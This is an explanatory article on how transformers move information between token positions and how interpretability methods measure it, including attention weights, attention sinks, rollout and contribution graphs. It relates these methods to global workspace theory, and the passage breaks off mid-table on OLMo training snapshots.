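# What attention weights, attention knockout and activation patching reveal about information flow between token positions

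## How information moves between token positions, and what global availability would require

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position. At every position, the model predicts the next token. Predicting well usually requires information from other positions. In "The capital of France is", the model predicts the answer at "is", but the answer depends on "France", one position back, and "capital", three positions back. Cross-position flow is the effect of content at one position on the computation at another. Researchers measure it by examining numbers that the network produces as it runs, or by altering the run and recording what changes.

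These measurements are also relevant to a question from the science of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information is conscious when many otherwise separate processes in the brain have access to it. Whether any information in a language model is this widely available depends partly on how it moves between token positions, because computations at one position cannot use information that stays at another.

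### The residual stream and the layers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation one token at a time. Many later language models, including GPT-3, keep only the decoder, which is the relevant part here.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. This vector had 512 entries in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and can have tens of thousands in large models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication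 channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part collects information from other positions. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position "separately and identically", as Vaswani and colleagues put it. Their decoder had six such layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

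The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and each adds its result to the residual stream. A head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it moves only a small part of the information at the source position. Two heads that link the same pair of positions can move quite different information.

### The attention formula

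Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. One head then computes the following.

1. It multiplies x_i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and does the same at every other position.
2. For each pair of positions it computes a score, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A high score means that the query at i matches the key at j.
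3. It sets s_ij to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. This is the causal mask.
4. It turns the scores of position i into attention weights with the softmax function, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and a masked position gets exactly 0.
5. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the product to x_i.

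With all positions packed into matrices, the core of the procedure fits on one line: Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Suppose a position can attend to three others, with scores of 1.1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 3, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing by √d keeps such scores in a moderate range. If the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division long vectors would produce very large scores. The softmax's gradients would then be too small for training to make progress.

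Elhage and colleagues separate two parts of this procedure. The weights A_ij determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it reads and how it writes the result at the destination. Position j contributes its value vector multiplied by the weight, and different matrices produce these two factors. Position j can also affect position i through its key, which enters the sum in the softmax, so changing the key at j changes the weight that i gives to every other position. Content at j can therefore alter what i receives from k even when the value vector at j contributes nothing.

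### Attention as the only route within a pass

A forward pass is one run of the network over a text. Within a pass, attention is the only operation that connects positions. The feed-forward layers, the additions to the stream, the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, and the final conversion into scores all work on one position at a time. Without attention, a transformer would process each token in isolation. Elhage and colleagues work through the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, which can at best learn how often each token follows the present one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding only feed-forward layers would not take it beyond these frequencies, because each prediction would still be computed from the present token's vector alone.

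An edge is a single attention link from one position to a later one, in one layer. A route is a chain of one or more edges. In a one-layer transformer every route is a single edge, but with more layers content can travel through intermediate positions. For example, a head in layer 3 can copy something from position 2 to position 5, and a head in layer 8 can copy it on to position 9. The number of possible routes grows very fast, because in each layer content can stay where it is or move to any later position. A twelve-layer model with only one head per layer would have 167,960 routes from the first position to the tenth. Measuring one edge or one layer reveals very little about these routes.

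The causal mask prevents information from moving to earlier positions, and information also cannot move to earlier layers. If layer 10 is the first to produce some information in a form that attention heads can use, later positions can read it from layer 11 onwards. Information first produced in the last layer cannot reach any other position during that forward pass.

Generated text provides a second route. Vaswani and colleagues call their model auto-regressive, meaning it takes its own earlier output as further input. A program picks one token from the prediction at the last position, appends it to the text, and runs the network on the longer sequence. The new token enters at the bottom layer, so a result that emerged only in the top layer can influence every layer at the next position. But this route carries little information. Picking one token from their English-German vocabulary of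 37,000 conveys at most about 15 bits, while a single attention head in their model moves a vector of 64 numbers.

Any comparison with the brain, where signals circulate through recurrent connections, depends partly on how much this loop matters. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the two in a collection of invited comments, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They regard transformers' lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from brains, but one that the loop through generated tokens may reduce. They also point out that all past tokens, however distant, remain jointly available to attention, which is unlike anything in human memory.

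The mask also prevents appended text from changing the vectors at earlier positions, which is useful to experimenters. For example, the five words of "Ana grew up in Lisbon" have the same vectors whatever question follows them.

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes the theory as follows. The mind consists of relatively autonomous modules, each specialised in a task such as vision or motor control, and a single workspace that connects them all. The modules work in parallel and produce far more information than the workspace can hold. Some of this information enters the workspace (uptake), which integrates and manipulates it (processing) and sends the result back to a wide range of modules (broadcast). Binocular rivalry illustrates the workspace's limited capacity. When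 an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, the subject sees the two pictures alternately rather than together.

Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, with Naccache and others, turned this into a theory about neurons. In their version, the workspace is a network of cells with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard et al., 2009) gives three conditions for visual information to become conscious on this model. Neurons in the visual cortex must represent it explicitly, the representation must be strong and last long enough to reach a second stage of processing, and the resulting activity must "ignite" into a self-sustaining state across much of the brain.

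The theory primarily explains access consciousness, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define as availability for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Whether access also brings subjective experience is a separate dispute that no measurement of information flow will settle. Dehaene and Naccache call the functional property global availability, meaning that we can talk about a piece of information, hold it in mind, combine it with other thoughts and apply it to whatever problem we choose.

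In the same collection of comments, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long break the theory down into four conditions, which go back to earlier work by Butlin, Long and colleagues on assessing AI systems:

- Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems that operate in parallel.
- Bottleneck: these connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so that something has to select what gets in.
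- Global broadcast: information in the workspace goes to all the modules.
- Selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace holds now, which allows the workspace to steer the modules through a complex task.

A transformer does not fit these conditions neatly because it has no obvious modules. Butlin and co-authors suggest that it may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they connect with one another. Token positions do not qualify as modules, because the model applies the same weights at every position.

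Whether the residual stream is a bottleneck depends on whether we consider a single position or the whole text. At a single position, the stream is narrow compared with the parts that use it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above. But every position has its own stream, so the total capacity grows with the length of the text, whereas the theory calls for one workspace.

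Selection has a partial counterpart in attention. A head computes its queries from the current state of the residual stream, so what it collects depends on what the stream already contains. But softmax weights vary continuously, and nothing in the attention formula resembles ignition.

Broadcast is the hardest condition to assess. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast the workspace with a pairwise architecture, in which modules communicate directly and do not pool their information. Attention resembles the pairwise architecture in that it has one score for every pair of positions. But the key and value that a head computes at position j are the same for every later position, and only the queries differ, which is closer to broadcast. The architecture alone does not settle which description is better, because that depends on how many later computations use the information from position j in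 a trained model.

Broadcast to all modules is a clear idea only in a system that has modules, and Butlin and co-authors concede that without them it is "less clear what global broadcast amounts to". The natural fix is to define global availability in terms of processes instead, such as naming a country, inferring a language, comparing two ages or choosing a tone of voice. Content is then globally available if many different processes can use it when their task calls for it. How many processes are needed remains an open question. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require a wide range of modules and Butlin and co-authors require all of them, but neither standard translates into a number for a system without modules.

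### Reachable, available, used

Three claims about content at a token position are easy to confuse. In the earlier sentence about Ana, suppose the model has computed at the position of "Lisbon" that the city is in Portugal.

Content is reachable if a route leads from its position to later ones. The causal mask in a transformer lets every later position attend to every earlier one, so content at any position is reachable if enough layers remain above it. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights. Some designs restrict attention to a window of nearby positions, an option Vaswani and colleagues already considered, but this only lengthens the routes. With a window of 100 positions, content needs about ten layers to cross a text of a thousand tokens. Since practically all content in the network is reachable, reachability cannot distinguish the contents of a workspace from other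 content.

Content is in use if it currently affects the output. If the sentence is followed by "The language she spoke as a child was", the model presumably draws on Portugal, but it does not if the next words are "Two plus two is". Having a channel does not guarantee that a model uses it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) trained small networks whose modules communicate through a built-in workspace, and one of the trained models left its broadcast nearly unused.

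He and Wu also point out that "use" covers two different situations. In their example, a network must answer where the football is. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. The first module may send the holder's name, which the second looks up in its own memory, or it may send the finished answer, which the second only passes on. Either way, the network answers correctly with the channel intact and fails when it is cut. On their reading, only the first case fits the theory, which takes conscious information to be information that other processes work with.

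Content is available to a process if the process would draw on it when a task called for it, even if no such task ever comes up. For example, Portugal is available to the process that infers languages if that process would draw on it to answer a question about language. Let U(c, t) be 1 if changing the content c would change the model's output on task t, and 0 otherwise. The model uses c on the current task if U is 1 for that task. Global availability requires U to be 1 across a large and varied set of tasks that call for c.

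Use on one task is weak evidence of global availability. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that attend from the current token to an earlier one and raise or lower the odds of particular next tokens. The model is using the earlier token, but the head may serve only that adjustment. Similarly, if changing Portugal to Norway doesn't affect how the model completes "Two plus two is", that isn't evidence against the country's availability, because the sum can be completed without it.

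A task "calls for" the content if changing the content changes the correct answer. This should be decided from the task alone, before looking at the model. Otherwise the claim would be impossible to refute, because a defender could always say that a task on which the content had no effect did not call for it. He and Wu follow a rule of this kind, picking their test cases from the facts of the small worlds they describe to the network and never from the network's answers.

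A later position may also not need to receive the inferred content, because the model could retrieve only the word "Lisbon" and compute "Portugal" there. Replacing "Lisbon" with "Oslo" in the text would change the answer either way, so that experiment shows that the word matters, but not whether the model inferred the country once and shared it or inferred it again wherever a task required it. Only sharing a single inference would be broadcast. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change the inferred country inside the network while keeping the word the same.

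Most measurements of cross-position flow cover a single task. An attention weight belongs to one head in one run on one text, and an intervention shows what changed in the output that the experimenter chose to measure. Each therefore gives at most one value of U, and often less. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which reports a workspace in Claude models, therefore distinguishes what a model is poised to say if the occasion arises from what it happens to say in one context. Transformers make it unusually easy to cover more tasks. Because appended text doesn't change the earlier vectors, an experimenter can put fifty different questions after the same sentence and be certain that the content at "Lisbon" is identical each time, which no one can arrange with a human brain. This works only if the question comes last, because an instruction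 placed before the sentence can change what the model computes at "Lisbon".

### A toy network

Real models are too large for anyone to say in advance what a correct measurement of flow would look like, but a network with one attention step is small enough to work through by hand. The example here uses single numbers instead of vectors. A reading position attends to three earlier positions, A, B and C, but not to itself.

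| Position | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 |

The collected sum is x = 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. The output is r = min(x/0.9, 1), so r rises in proportion to x until x reaches 0.9, then stays at 1. Here x/0.9 is about 2.2, so r = 1.

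## Attention weights and attention rollout

An attention weight is one position's share in the sum that an attention head computes at another position. Attention weights are the easiest measure of information flow to obtain, because the network computes them during a normal run and researchers only have to save them. They leave out several factors that determine what information the model uses, so a heatmap of the weights over a text gives an incomplete picture of it.

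In the toy network, position A has 60% of the attention weight, so it would rank first in a heatmap of the weights. But weight times value is 0 for A and 1 each for B and C.

In a real head the values are vectors, and both their length and their direction matter. The output matrix lengthens some and shortens others before the result reaches the residual stream. Even a large contribution makes no difference if later layers cancel it or don't use it. The cap on the toy network's output is a simple example.

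### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known tests of attention weights used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, rather than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks that read each text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the network makes its prediction from the average. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

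For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by weight, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word) and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the weights had a τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On messages about hockey or baseball, both figures were between 0.05 and 0.14. Agreement with the gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks when they used a simpler network that processes each word separately. This suggests that the recurrent network lowered the agreement, because its vector at each word also contains information about neighbouring words. The weight on a position is therefore not a weight on that word alone. The same is true of a transformer from the second layer on.

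For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and often saw almost no change in the output, even where one word had most of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the prediction was the same. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, where shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few telling words decide these cases.

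Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second test. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, one text at a time, and no trained network need ever produce such weights. With a yes-or-no output and 179 words in an average review, it is no surprise that some alternative works. They ran four experiments of their own:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On two news tasks the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention was doing almost nothing there, so they dropped both tasks.
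- They retrained the networks from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one sentiment task they hardly varied, but on records without diabetes they varied a great deal.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights.
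- They trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with different weights. This worked. On film reviews one such network scored 0.906, as good as the original, with weights at a distance of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69.

Most of the weights from these copies worked poorly in the simpler network, which scored 0.700 with them on film reviews and 0.905 with the original weights. On an anaemia task, however, the copies' weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful to the computation or only plausible, and that researchers who want the one faithful explanation should be wary of attention weights.

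*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected to the fourth experiment because a network trained to copy every prediction, including mistakes, will tend to pick up the same patterns in the data, which narrows the search for alternatives. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the experiment's method to produce different weights for question answering or for inference between sentences. How freely one set of weights can replace another seems to depend heavily on the task.

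The third experiment is good evidence that trained weights contain information about which words matter, but it does not show that a weight measures how much content moved in a particular run. In the shuffling test, an unchanged output does not mean that nothing moved. If we shuffle the toy network's weights so that B or C gets the 0.6, x becomes 4 and r stays at 1. We would conclude from the test that the weights are irrelevant, although B and C supply everything the reader collects.

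### Correcting for the value vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of the vector that a head moves from position j to position i, instead of the attention weight A_ij alone. This vector is A_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) is the result of applying the head's value and output matrices to the vector x_j at position j. For the toy network, the length ‖A_ij f(x_j)‖ gives the correct values of 0, 1 and 1.

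They applied it to BERT, a transformer without a causal mask. Kevin Clark and colleagues had earlier found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that ends each passage, but that changing these weights barely affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector. Where the weight is large, the vector tends to be short, so the product of weight and length stays small. They also found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity has a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a heatmap of the weights would not show this effect.

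In translation, attention weights can be checked against human judgments of which German word corresponds to which English one. In a German-English transformer, the best layer's weights gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, and the corrected measure gave 25.0%. The word-alignment program fast_align had an error rate of 28.4%.

A length has no direction, however, so two long vectors that cancel each other would both count as large contributions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each vector points along the head's total output o_i:

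c_ij = A_ij × (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, f(x_j))

These contributions sum to 1, and a position that works against the total has a negative contribution. In the toy network, the contributions are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. To test the measure, the researchers set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted text, then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, contribution weights identified the tokens that mattered most accurately, and raw attention weights did so least accurately. Adding direction helped more than adding length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight alone accounts for 45% of the variance in contributions from ordinary tokens, but only 8% of the variance in contributions from the first token.

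### Attention sinks

The first token is such an outlier because it is usually an attention sink, a position that gets a large weight although heads collect little content from it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks by this mismatch, so A in the toy network qualifies. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

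Many models put the same special token at the start of every text. The causal mask lets this first position attend only to itself, so its vector in each layer is the same for every text and contains no information about what follows. Yet nearly every later position attends to it in most heads, so on a map of attention weights the start token would look like the ideal broadcast hub of a global workspace.

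Probing results support this argument. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict a text's topic from the vector at a single position. In Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy at a position with an attention weight of 0.99 was 0.219, no better than chance. In Mistral-7B, the classifiers were most accurate at positions with attention weights below 0.01.

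The first position can also receive a large weight when it holds a lot of content. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) puts a trained vector there from which the model can reconstruct a whole passage. In some layers, this vector receives 20 to 60% of the attention. The weights alone would not distinguish it from an ordinary start token.

#### How sinks form

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the process in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of the second layer writes very large values into a few entries of the first position's vector. Normalisation rescales the vector before each attention step, and these entries dominate the result, so the key at this position is almost the same whichever token is there. Some heads learn queries that match this key. In the models they tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary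 have this effect when placed first. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also finds that the attention weight on the first token and the length of its vector both jump at around the second layer of Llama 2 7B.

Attention sinks do not need these enormous values, though. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, an extra normalisation step cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the share of heads with a sink only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

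#### What sinks are for

Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, even when no position holds information relevant to the head. The head can still keep its output small by attending to a position with a very short value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. The start token has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there.

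Barbero and colleagues argue that heavy attention to the first token keeps deep models from mixing information too much, which would make the vectors at different positions alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other positions without the start token than with it. If so, larger models should need more protection, and the share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 does rise from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 78% in the 405B model. However, removing the start token can damage a model in other ways, which weakens the evidence from the Gemma experiment. In small models they trained with this token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

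Sun and colleagues added a learned gate that scales each head's output based on the current vector, giving their models another way to switch heads off. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the model predicted text equally well. This supports the idea that sinks act as an off switch, but counts against Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that capable models need sinks.

The two groups' results on text length are harder to reconcile. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token texts and many in models trained on longer ones. In Sun and colleagues' larger models, the share stayed between 42% and 46% as the maximum length went from 256 to 4,096 tokens. It dropped to 13% when training ignored predictions at the first 1,024 positions, again without hurting performance. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate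 on nearby words.

A sink can also affect the output directly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that its value vector is short but points away from those of other tokens, and that shrinking it to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B made predictions worse. They think this vector cancels the accumulated effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens. A start token can do this without transferring any information about the text, because it always adds the same vector, in varying amounts.

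Sinks at later positions are different because those positions can attend to the text before them. Punctuation marks can become sinks, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that appear in the middle layers and last for a variable number of layers. Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty or store information for later use, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes as a staging area. Attention weights cannot show which is true of a sink in the middle of a text.

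Some recent models have fewer attention weights to inspect. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers carry forward a fixed-size state instead of computing softmax weights over all earlier positions.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced two methods for measuring whole routes instead of single edges. Both combine the weights of all layers into one estimate of how much each input token contributes to each position. The simpler one, attention rollout, has three steps:

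1. Average the attention weights of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix W per layer.
2. Mix it with the identity matrix, A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I. The identity stands for the residual stream, which keeps what a position already has.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, R = A_L ⋯ A_2 A_1. Row i of R contains the shares of the input tokens at position i.

Take three tokens and two layers. In both layers tokens 1 and 2 attend only to token 1, and token 3 attends only to token 2. After the second step, each layer has this matrix:

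| Reading position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives token 3 shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 from tokens 1, 2 and 3. Each share is the sum of the routes from that token to token 3, and the value of a route is the product of the attention weights along it. Token 3 never attends to token 1, but token 1 still has a share because its content can move to token 2 in the first layer and to token 3 in the second, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Token 2 has two routes because its content can move to token 3 in either layer.

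Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each token to the receiving token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest step allows, and routes that share a step share its capacity. With token 3 as the receiving token, the results are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. They don't sum to 1 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately. Rollout and attention flow rank the tokens alike here, but their results diverge in deeper networks. A single route of ten steps at 0.5 each counts about 0.001 in rollout but 0.5 in attention flow. Attention flow also takes far more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

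### Assumptions that fail

Averaging the heads treats them all as equally important. If one head copies "France" and three others attend to a sink token, "France" gets a quarter of the average even if it supplies all the information that reaches the current position. Some variants try to correct this. For example, *GMAR* (2025) weights the heads of image models by their gradients.

Rollout also ignores value vectors, so it has the same error as the raw weights. For the toy network, it gives A a share of 0.3 and B and C 0.1 each. Because every share is positive, it also counts a contribution that cancels another as an addition.

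Rollout leaves out the feed-forward layers, or MLPs, although they change the information that attention can move. If a feed-forward layer at "Lisbon" computes that the city is in Portugal and a later head copies the result, rollout credits the position of "Lisbon", just as it would if the head had copied the word. Rollout therefore cannot show whether the model inferred the country once and shared it with other positions.

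Rollout's fixed residual share is also wrong, because it assumes that every layer replaces half of every vector. Sun and colleagues found that the middle layers add amounts to the enormous values at sink positions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the existing values. A head that attends mostly to a sink also barely changes the vector at the position it attends from.

In a model with a causal mask, these errors build up in one direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If the three-token example continues for six layers, token 1's share at token 3 rises from 0.25 to 0.89. If every position instead gives 80% of its attention to a sink at the first token, each layer transfers 40% of the remaining share to that token after mixing with the identity. After 32 layers, less than a ten-millionth is left for all other tokens combined. If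 the first token is a start token, rollout has assigned almost all of the share to a position that holds no information about the text. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask, and warned that in other models both methods would favour early tokens unless researchers correct for how many positions each token can attend to.

### Tests of rollout against interventions

Their main test used a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. Raw weights from the first layer reached 0.69, presumably because each vector there still mostly represents its own word. Rollout and attention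 flow had almost no advantage in a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. In that test, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

Rollout does worse on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to such a model and compared it with a method that alters the attention to each token and measures how the output changes. On a question-answering benchmark, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the altered-attention method. Part of the gap may come from the adaptation, since rollout does not depend on what the model is predicting and its inventors did not design it for generative models.

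A more recent comparison separates the effect of the value vectors. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents a method for scoring the influence of input tokens in text-generating models. Part of the method is a rollout that includes value vectors and counts only routes to the predicted position. Replacing this rollout with plain rollout worsened the scores on all three measures in a test against interventions. The method's developers ran the comparison to justify their own design, but the result agrees with the removal experiments of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, where raw attention weights did worst.

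## Contribution graphs and gradient attribution

Attention rollout follows routes through all the layers, but it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Contribution graphs and gradient methods include both. A contribution graph splits each vector in the network into the terms that add up to it and compares each term with the sum. A gradient method calculates how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in an activation. Like rollout, both methods work without a separate experiment for each edge, so they can cover every edge in a network, which is rarely practical with interventions on large models.

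### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) draws a graph for a single prediction. Its nodes are the vectors at each token position after the attention part and after the feed-forward part of each layer. Its edges are the terms that add up to each vector. For a vector after the attention part, the terms are the previous vector at that position and one term A_ij f(x_j), whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measured, for every head and every position it reads from. For a vector after the feed-forward part, the terms are the previous vector and the feed-forward output. The graph therefore has edges within a position as well as between positions.

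If a vector y is the sum of terms z_1, …, z_m, the importance of each term is its share of the total proximity:

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ_k proximity(z_k, y)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the toy network, the sum is 2 and the terms are 0 for A and 1 each for B and C. A has proximity 2 − 2 = 0, and B and C each have proximity 2 − 1 = 1. The importances are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the method avoids the mistake about A that occurs with raw weights and rollout.

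The method goes wrong when large terms cancel. Suppose the three terms were 5, −4 and 1, which also add up to 2. The first two are so far from the sum that their proximity is 0, so the smallest term gets an importance of 1. The method also treats the attention weights as constants, so it gives no credit to a position that affects the reader only through its key, by drawing attention away from other positions.

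Ferrando and Voita extract the important part of the graph from the top down:

1. Start with the final vector at the position that makes the prediction.
2. Compute the importance of every edge that leads into it, and keep those above a threshold τ.
3. Go to the vectors where these edges begin and repeat the second step, down to the input.

They set τ between 0.01 and 0.04. Each edge only has to pass the threshold at the vector it leads into, so a route of three edges with importance 0.04 each can stay in the graph although the product of the three is below 0.0001. The graph can also miss information that arrives in many small pieces. At a threshold of 0.03, forty edges of 0.02 each would all disappear, even if together they supplied 80% of a vector.

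### Importance overall and relative to a contrast

Most earlier work on such graphs relied on activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with the one from a run on another input. Researchers had used it on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to find circuits, which are small sets of components that perform a task. One task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For this task, the other input has three different names, so neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer.

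Ferrando and Voita found mostly the same attention heads on this task, along with several that were active in nearly every prediction but absent from the known circuit. These extra heads dropped out when they also built graphs for the contrast inputs and took the difference. The comparison also showed that some heads in the known circuit, which attend to the previous token, are important for both inputs and not specific to the task. A contribution graph measures overall importance, while patching measures importance relative to a contrast, which is probably why patching left out the extra heads.

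Their second task shows how much patching results depend on the choice of contrast. The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The original study used a start year ending in 01 as the contrast. In the contribution graphs, the heads that compare numbers were about as important for that prompt as for the 1741 prompt, presumably because the model still has to rule out 00. They became less important when the start year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, though one could equally say that the two contrasts test different things.

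However, subtracting two contribution graphs can hide differences that patching would reveal. Suppose a head copies "Portugal" to a later position in one run and "Norway" in the other, with the same importance in both. The head drops out of the difference between the graphs, but patching its output from one run into the other would change the answer. We would expect a broadcast channel to use the same heads whatever the content, so the subtraction would remove it.

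The main advantage of contribution graphs is speed. For 50 examples of the names task, they took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method called ACDC. They also need no contrast input, which helps when no natural one exists. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used them for this reason to compare English and Chinese. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, how often each head appeared in the graphs for the names task correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with only 0.48 between the names and past-tense tasks in English. Patching supported the conclusion that the two languages share a circuit, but the contribution graphs tended to be larger and to contain more general-purpose components.

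### Findings in Llama 2 and OLMo

The method works on any text, so Ferrando and Voita could apply it to 1,000 ordinary web sentences in Llama 2 7B. Some of the heads that were most important within their layer attended to the previous token. Others, in the lower layers, merged the pieces of a word that the tokenizer had split. The heads most important for addition were among the least important on ordinary text. Other heads were important specifically for code or for languages other than English.

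They also found that Llama 2 processes the first full stop in a text much like a start token. In most layers, neither attention nor the feed-forward part contributed noticeably to the vector at that position. This happened even in "St. Thomas", where the full stop doesn't end a sentence. The position is probably an attention sink, with a few very large entries in its vector. If so, the low importance is hard to interpret, because almost anything a layer adds is small compared with those entries.

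Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, used the method to follow a model through training. They gave OLMo-7B sentences expressing 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, and drew graphs for 40 snapshots and the finished model. A head counted as active if it appeared in more than 10% of the relevant graphs. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024:

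| Type of head | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
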